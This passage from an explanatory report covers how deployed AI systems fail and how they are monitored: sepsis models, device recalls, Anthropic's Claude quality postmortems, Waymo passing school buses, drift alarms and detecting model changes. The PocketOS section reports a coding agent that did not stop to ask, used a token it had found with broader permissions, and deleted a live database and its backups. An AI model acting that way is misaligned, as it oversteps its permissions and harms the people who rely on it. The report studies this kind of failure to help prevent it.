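A model's average performance across hospitals is a poor guide to how it will perform at the next one. Patel and colleagues combined 11 results for the first sepsis model and got an average AUROC of 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 0.70 that reflects only the uncertainty in the average. The nine hospitals alone ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If a tenth hospital resembled them and results were normally distributed, its AUROC could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.49 and 0.82, or from no better than chance to nearly as good as Epic claimed. A hospital with a very different case mix might fall outside that range.

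Unlike some other Epic models, the Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, was almost as accurate in outside tests as in Epic's own, averaging 0.79 against 0.80. Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adjusted locally. But the old results still matter, because more than 100 healthcare organisations were using the first version in August 2025.

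### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Recalls show performance in use less precisely, but they cover far more products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of those recalls.

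Of the recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that took the same regulatory route. Many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which inflates that share. But recalls still came early when the analysis accounted for each device's time on the market. An estimated 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two after that.

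Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. The true figure could plausibly be from 1.6 to 4.7. Company type was even more strongly associated with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls.

In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between validation and recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one,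 but the margins of error overlapped widely.

Hardware may explain some of the original gap, because Lee and colleagues did not adjust for it. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. However, the method Ren and colleagues used pulls weak associations towards zero, so their result is not good evidence that validation makes no difference.

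Many recalls also have little to do with a model's predictions. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), software problems caused 75% of 113 recalls, but these included lost scans and delays in starting the hardware. One device had a battery that ran down too soon. A manufacturer can also correct a bad model with an update that it doesn't label as a recall. The number of recalls could therefore be higher or lower than the number of AI failures serious enough to need correction.

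### Effects on patients and staff

A sepsis model's accuracy alone can't show whether it saves lives. A correct alert changes nothing if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, and a false one can lead to unnecessary treatment. The 2021 study by Wong and colleagues did not measure deaths. In its reply, Epic cited research at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated Epic's system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Other changes in care, such as better staffing, could also explain the reduction. Researchers could separate the system's effect from those changes by randomly assigning wards to work with or without alerts and comparing deaths.

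Staff can also change the results that evaluators use to judge the model. The clinical definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a borderline patient whose organs are already under strain, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct, even though the patient would not have met the definition without the alert. If an alert instead leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition, and the alert counts as false.

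Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely, although opposite errors could cancel out. The Boston hospitals avoided the problem by running the model silently, but a silent test can't show whether nurses would start to ignore the alerts after 24 false ones, or check patients less often because they expected an alert.

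Few studies follow patients' outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Lunde linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

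## Investigations of failures in service

Recall counts show how many products failed but seldom how they failed. Investigators look for the cause by working backwards from the harm through logs, software changes and people's decisions. Cases from 2025 and 2026 that are documented well enough to trace this way include two periods of poor answers from Anthropic's Claude models, Waymo's robotaxis driving past stopped school buses, and a coding agent that deleted a company's database.

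### Three server faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users the same quality of answers on all of them. In August 2025 some users complained that the answers had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but by the end of the month there were enough for it to investigate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models.

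| Fault | Models | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, first fixed 4 September | Worse answers |
| Wrong server settings | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Likeliest token lost | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August, removed 4–12 September | Unlikely words in place of likely ones |

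The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 55% chance of at least one bad answer, but hardly anyone would get many. If routing were perfectly sticky, one user in 125 would get 100 bad answers and the rest would get none. Some people could therefore accurately report a collapse in quality while others accurately reported no problem. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at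 least one message misrouted.

The token fault's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that on Google's chips the most likely token was sometimes missing from the candidates at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank the tokens differently. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes give completely wrong results at certain batch sizes.

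Suppose a refund agent gives "approve" a probability of 95%, "deny" 4% and everything else 1%. If "approve" is dropped from the options, the software writes "deny" 80% of the time. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and tried changes on small groups of users first, but these tests didn't detect the decline. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so scoring only its final answers would not have revealed the fault. While misrouting affected only 0.8% of requests, it would barely have changed an average score. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

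Anthropic revised its diagnosis during the investigation. Its *Model output quality* (2025), a log on the company's status page, listed two faults on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later. The full report on 17 September described three faults. Engineers removed the new code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution but never reproduced the token fault there, so it remains uncertain how far that fault spread.

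Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, added a test for unexpected characters, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. A test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have found the routing fault.

### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers a second series of complaints. This time Anthropic traced the decline to changes in the product and found nothing wrong with the models or the servers.

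On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the tool look frozen. In the company's own tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse answers with much shorter waits. Users could raise the setting, but most didn't. After complaints, Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The change had worked as intended, but the company had misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed.

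The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it at every later step. Engineers meant the change to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

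On 16 April, Anthropic added a standing instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop on one test out of many could be chance, but that is less likely when two models show it.

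| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Less reasoning by default |
| 26 March – 6 April | Less reasoning by default, lost reasoning after a break |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning after a break |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–20 April | Brevity instruction |

Over these weeks, a customer who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until 16 April. Another who kept the default settings and left sessions idle during long breaks would have seen quality fall in early March, fall again at the end of the month, recover in two stages and then drop once more. Taken together, their complaints would look like random decline, although each change had a definite start, end and group of affected users.

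The lost-reasoning bug got past code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Staff were therefore testing something different from what customers had. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, to test on each model every change to the standing instructions, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

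InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had moved from researching before it edited code to editing first. The timing and symptoms match Anthropic's explanation, but the audit can't show how much each of the changes Anthropic listed contributed. Users also complained that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Anthropic's report doesn't discuss this, so its list of causes may be incomplete.

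### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and must stay stopped. The law applies at every encounter.

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report about a driverless Waymo (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car had stopped for a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September and then driven around it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

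Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to an interaction between an old feature and a new one. The cars already had software to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path.

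Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December the company recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the changes sufficient and declined a request from the authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

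#### Violations after the correction

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the city's school district, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because installation continued until 17 November and some of the cars may not have been updated yet.

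Later violations are better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes one on 1 December, when the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses that month for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January.

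The district added five violations to its count in roughly five or six school weeks, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. A difference that small could easily be chance. The correction may have helped, but the Austin figures are too limited to show whether it did. They do show that the violations hadn't stopped.

An incident on 12 January may explain why one correction wasn't enough. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Correcting the car's prediction software wouldn't prevent this, because the wrong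 answer came from the person meant to help when the software was uncertain.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that Waymo's recall explanation doesn't match many of the videos, because some cars never visibly slowed down. That would suggest at least one further cause. Talk1370 reports in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* that the NTSB added another violation, on 25 March, to its investigation.

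In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction. The period after the correction was much longer than the two months in which the faulty release had been in wide use, so this doesn't mean that violations became more frequent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and has not found that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB was still investigating in November.

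#### The overall crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers.

These figures can be right even if the cars handle school buses badly, because a dangerous pass that hits no one does not add to the crash count. The 271.3 million miles were also driven on many software versions, and Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release.

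Koopman and Waymo differ mainly over whether a good overall record can make up for a specific weakness. Koopman holds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in each situation, and he believes the school bus violations show that Waymo's safety case has collapsed. Suspending the service could put some passengers in cars with human drivers, who crash more often by Waymo's figures. Waymo could instead restrict its operating conditions without shutting down at school hours. Koopman suggests routing cars away from known bus stops and treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading children.

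Koopman also compares violation rates. About 200 Waymos in Austin committed 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he estimates the figure for human drivers at around 1%. The comparison is rough because a robotaxi drives for much of the day and so meets far more buses than a private car. The fair measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped buses a week in Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.15%, but if they met 50, it would be 3%. Waymo has cited thousands of safe encounters a week across the country, according to Carrier Management (2026), but that figure is too vague to establish the failure rate in Austin.

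### The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run reservations and payments. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

Press accounts, which rely heavily on Crane's post, give this sequence:

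1. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. Instead of stopping to ask, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It used an access token it had found, which had wider permissions than PocketOS's staff realised.
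4. The volume held the live data, and Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
5. The recent backups were on the same volume, so they went too.

Rental companies could not use the system during a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, and that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, and a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) credits Railway with helping.

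The deletion is well supported, since Railway recovered the data. The agent's reasons are much less certain. Crane says the agent confessed in writing to breaking its safety rules, and the claim that it acted against instructions depends largely on this confession. But a language model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible explanation from the conversation, which may not match the actual cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* also advises caution about details that came from the chatbot. Railway's server logs could confirm which command the agent sent, but not its reason for sending it.

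A token with narrower permissions or a confirmation step could have prevented the deletion even if the agent had made the same mistake. Backups stored elsewhere would have shortened the outage. Engineers can add all three safeguards without having to make the model more reliable.

### How the causes compare

In three of these failures, a weakness had been present for some time before something exposed it. Anthropic's token shortcut was already faulty while the workaround hid the fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses when the new predictions triggered it at the wrong moment. PocketOS's token could already delete live data when the agent found it. A team testing only the latest change would have had no obvious reason to check the older part.

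The failures differed more in how long they lasted.

| Failure | First known case | How it came to light | Time until corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests misrouted | 5 August 2025 | User complaints | 30 days to the first fix |
| Claude reasoning lost | 26 March 2026 | User complaints | 15 days |
| Claude brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | Broader tests after complaints | 4 days |
| Waymo passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Company monitoring, a media report, bus cameras | 56 days to full installation, but violations continued |
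| PocketOS deletion | April 2026 | Immediate loss of service | 30-hour outage |

A single poor answer from Claude is weak evidence of a fault, because the model gives some poor answers even when everything is working. Anthropic needed many complaints before it could see a pattern, and better monitoring would have shortened the faults. One video of a Waymo passing a bus is enough to establish a violation, but finding every cause was hard. The PocketOS deletion was obvious at once, but the damage was complete within seconds, so preventing it required a barrier in place beforehand.

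### The limits of incident data

Incident reports rarely give a failure rate, because they count failures but not the times the system worked. The count also depends on how closely the system is monitored. Austin had cameras on all 519 of its school buses, so it recorded robotaxi violations that a district without them would miss. For January 2026, Carrier Management gives a total of at least 19 violations there, Education Week (2026) gives 23 and School Transportation News gives 24. A lack of reports from a city doesn't show that its robotaxis are safe, because the city may have no cameras to record violations.

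When several reports of an event all come from one person, they can also look like independent confirmation. Errors spread through such reports too. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday, and Crane's post from that day says the deletion happened "yesterday". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss but omits the later recovery. The number of entries in incident databases depends partly on press coverage, which limits its use as a measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

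An investigation of one event also cannot establish what would have happened without the AI, because it has no comparison group. On 12 January, five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the same school bus, so a human driver in its place might have done so too. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. A tired engineer with the same token could also have deleted PocketOS's database.

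Companies also write many of these reports themselves and choose what to include. Anthropic and Waymo had the best access to the evidence, but they also had the most to lose from it. The NTSB's account of the remote assistant is valuable partly because the NTSB is an outside body.

Still, investigators find combinations that no tester had thought to try. None of the experiments in the earlier sections would have tested what happens when an engineer removes an old workaround, or when a remote assistant gives a confident wrong answer. Once investigators have found such a combination, others can turn it into a test. Anthropic, for example, gave its automated code reviewer the code that had caused Claude to lose its reasoning. With enough of the surrounding code to read, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one known bug, and the engineers already knew which code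 to supply, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would catch new bugs.

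## Monitoring performance over months and years

Anthropic learned of both declines in Claude largely from users' complaints. Monitoring is meant to catch such declines sooner by measuring a system's performance for as long as people use it.

### Three kinds of change

A refund agent's performance can drift because its inputs change, the right answers change or the agent itself changes. If the airline opens routes to Japan, a tenth of its messages may arrive in Japanese, which the agent handles poorly. This is called *data drift*. If a court rules that airlines must also refund seat fees, the messages look the same but decisions that used to be right are now wrong, which is called *concept drift*. The supplier may also replace the model without changing its name.

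| What changed | Mix of incoming requests | Old test cases with the old answer key | New cases graded under current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Shifts | Same score | Worse if the agent handles the new requests badly |
| Right answers | Same | Same score | Worse |
| The system | Same | Results change | Worse if the change did harm |

The old test cases can't reveal the effect of the court ruling until someone corrects the answer key. Average accuracy can also hide a change in the inputs. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training chapter, cites a healthcare study in which a dedicated drift detector revealed a shift in the data caused by COVID-19 that overall accuracy did not.

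### A monitoring system step by step

1. **Log every request.** The airline records the message, the agent's actions, and the version of the model, instructions, tools and server. Without the versions, engineers can't match a decline to its cause. The logs contain customers' details, so the airline also has to limit who can read them.
2. **Rerun a fixed test suite.** Each night, the live system answers the same 500 old requests. *RADE* (2026) suggests counting the requests on which two versions choose different outcomes, such as paying or passing the case to a person. This shows staff which requests to inspect, but it misses an agent that still pays and now pays the wrong amount.
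3. **Compare the inputs.** Suppose cancellations usually make up 60% of requests, date changes 30% and baggage claims 10%, and this week the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. Half the sum of the differences is 15 points, so 15% of requests would have to change type to restore the usual mix.
4. **Grade a random sample.** Staff work out the right decision for some of each day's requests without seeing the agent's.
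5. **Collect user reports.** Sorting complaints by date, version and type of customer can expose a fault that affects only one group.
6. **Release updates gradually.** *Compatibility gates*, which *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes, are automatic checks that block an update until someone reviews any failure. An update that passes might then handle 5% of requests while the old version handles the rest. Both versions face the same storms and holidays, so a difference between them probably comes from the update.
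7. **Sound an alarm.** The airline decides in advance how bad the results must be before someone investigates.
8. **Roll back.** Engineers restore the previous version, provided that the supplier still offers it. This can't recover refunds already paid, and it doesn't help after the court ruling, because the old version doesn't know the new rule either.

Standard software alarms can't replace these steps, because they count crashes and failed requests, and a model that gives fluent wrong answers causes neither. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends also tracking the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones, and estimates that a silent model change takes between a day and several weeks to detect.

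### An alarm rule with numbers

Suppose staff grade 100 randomly chosen decisions a day. The agent normally averages 10 errors a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and the airline wants to know if the average rises to 13. An alarm set for any day with more than 19 errors, three standard deviations above normal, would rarely go off even after that rise.

The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses instead:

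S today = max(0, S yesterday + errors today − 11.5)

The 11.5 is halfway between 10 and 13. At the normal error rate, the sum tends to fall by 1.5 a day and so stays near zero. At the higher rate it tends to rise by 1.5 a day. Here the alarm sounds when S exceeds 12:

| Day | Errors | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 13 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 16 | 12.5 (alarm) |

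The worst of these days had 16 errors, so the single-day rule would have stayed silent. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These averages assume that daily counts follow a normal distribution:

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay after errors rise to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 9 | 119 days | 6 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 12 | 340 days | 8 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 15 | 940 days | 10 days |
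| More than 19 errors in a day | 740 days | 44 days |

Real error counts are slightly skewed towards high values, so false alarms would come somewhat more often than this. An airline with a million requests a year makes about 80 extra wrong decisions each day the higher error rate continues. Raising the threshold from 9 to 15 would therefore lead to roughly 330 more wrong decisions per real decline, but would cut false alarms from three a year to about one every two and a half years. The lower threshold is probably better if each false alarm takes up a team's afternoon, but probably not if each one stops all refunds for a day.

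### Late and missing labels

The calculation assumes that staff know the right answer the same day. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who say that these answers, called labels, are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. A customer the agent wrongly refuses may complain six weeks later, and one it wrongly pays will probably never report the mistake.

Late labels make recent performance look too good. Suppose the agent is wrong on 10% of requests and half of its errors are found within a month. The agent then appears 95% accurate on last month's requests and 90% accurate on those from the spring, so a chart shows an improvement that never happened. The airline can avoid this by counting only the errors found within a fixed time of each decision, such as 30 days, when it compares months.

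Missing labels are harder to correct for. If only refused customers complain, an agent that starts approving every request will reduce complaints to zero while the airline loses money. The airline can catch this by immediately grading a small random sample of decisions, including approvals. It can also track quantities that need no labels, such as the share of requests approved, but these can change even when the agent is working correctly, so a change is only a reason to grade more decisions.

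### Why small declines escape notice

To compare accuracy before and after a change on two separate sets of tasks, a tester needs this many tasks in each set:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the 5% significance level, as in the earlier comparison of agents.

| Accuracy before and after | Tasks needed in each set |
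|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% and 77% | 2,940 |
| 80% and 79% | 25,600 |

A test suite of 500 tasks will usually miss a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%. About 800 graded decisions were enough for the CUSUM alarm to detect a three-point decline because it treated the normal error rate as known, checked only for increases in it, and started from 90% accuracy, where results vary less.

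Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed. Most tasks get the same result from both, so only those that flip between right and wrong carry information about the change. If f is the share that flips and d is the difference in accuracy, the tester needs

n = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

Detecting a three-point decline takes about 860 tasks if 10% of them flip between success and failure, and about 430 if 5% do. If success on every task were a matter of chance, as it is for the invented System B, about 34% would flip and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

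*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for models altered to run faster, based on how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right on the same tasks. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 65 go from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. If the alteration were harmless, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of 65 or more of the 100 changes being for the worse would be only about 0.2%. Treating the two sets of scores as separate samples would put the probability of a drop that large at about 5%. Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping tasks whose results are unlikely to change, which let them cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the changes. Their test confirmed a decline of 0.79 points in a Llama model running partly at lower precision.

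Pairing works for a fixed test suite or for logged requests that engineers replay through both versions. It doesn't work for comparing this month's customer requests with last month's, because customers asked different things.

The misrouting of 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests would have been harder still to detect. Even if all those requests had failed, an average score of 80% would have fallen only to 79.4%. Detecting a drop that small by comparing two separate samples takes about 62,000 tasks in each. But if the logs record which server handled each request, five wrong answers in a row from one server are strong evidence of a fault, because a server that is 80% accurate would produce them by chance only about three times in 10,000.

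### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

Many users thought so by the summer of 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. These results for GPT-4 come from the revised paper:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
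| The same code with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering multi-step questions with a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Later, cheaper adjustments affect which of those abilities it displays in response to a given prompt.

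The June version wrote better code but had started to put formatting marks around it, which stopped the code from running. With the search tool, by contrast, the formatting problem was in March, when GPT-4 often found the answer but wrote it in a format that the tool's software couldn't read.

The prime number test was more controversial. In the first version of the paper, every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task.

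The revised paper used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still scored 84%, whereas always giving the same answer would score 50%. This may be because the revised test included even numbers and multiples of five among its composites, while Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with a factor below 30. If the March version got every prime right, it must have classified 68% of the composites correctly, which is about the share that end in an even digit or a 5. It may have identified easy composites without being able to do the full calculation.

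The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made no difference in June, by which time the average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four. Testers can test whether an ability remains by trying other prompts. If one restores the old score, the ability is still there, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued it was in this case. If none does, the ability may be lost, though a better prompt could still exist.

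For a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly, the failure rate rose from 48% to 90% whatever the explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changed behaviour can hurt users just as much as lost capability. It therefore makes sense to score each output twice, once as delivered and once after removing formatting. If only the first score drops, the company needs a new prompt or a repair to the surrounding software, and if both drop, it may need a different model.

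The size of the change also depended on the task. Chen and colleagues report that *ChatLog* (2023), a project that retested ChatGPT daily and monthly, found mostly shifts below 5% on common benchmarks. The programmer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

### Checking a hosted model from outside

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its files, but since 2025 researchers have developed cheap ways to tell when the model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the letter "x" once an hour, asks for a single token in reply, and records the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly because of rounding, so the method compares the averages from one set of 24 requests with those from the next.

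Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected models whose files are public, which users might expect to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for older methods. However, the checks require probabilities, which only 23% of the accessible endpoints on a large marketplace reported.

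*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its answers alone. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are practically tied for the highest score, because a very small change in the model then becomes visible at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a tied token has a 50% chance of being the answer, but if an update raises its score by 0.05, the chance rises to 99.3%. At a temperature of 1, the same update would raise it only to 51.2%.

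Chauvin and colleagues tried random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept five that gave more than one answer. They recorded 50 answers to each, then collected three more at every check. When two answers to a prompt are equally likely, all three will match a quarter of the time, but this would happen by chance on all five prompts only once in 1,000 checks. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice that the company had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. The other seven have no direct confirmation.

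A detected change may come from an improvement, a new chip or a cheaper version of the model, so the customer still has to rerun a test suite to learn whether performance fell. A one-token check would also have missed the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, because the bug was in the product around the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company could recognise unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model. *You've Changed* (2025) compares longer samples of text and suggests that developers share the cost through community-run observatories.

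Tests of behaviour also need a baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. As in tests of rewording, a repeat run of the same version shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey, while two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% or 7.0% of answers.

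Outside checks matter more because companies don't announce every change to their models. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced change, customers may be using a different model from the one described in a compliance document.

### Complaints compared with measurements

Users can become harder to please while a model stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this using 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and cover pairs of models whose versions never changed.

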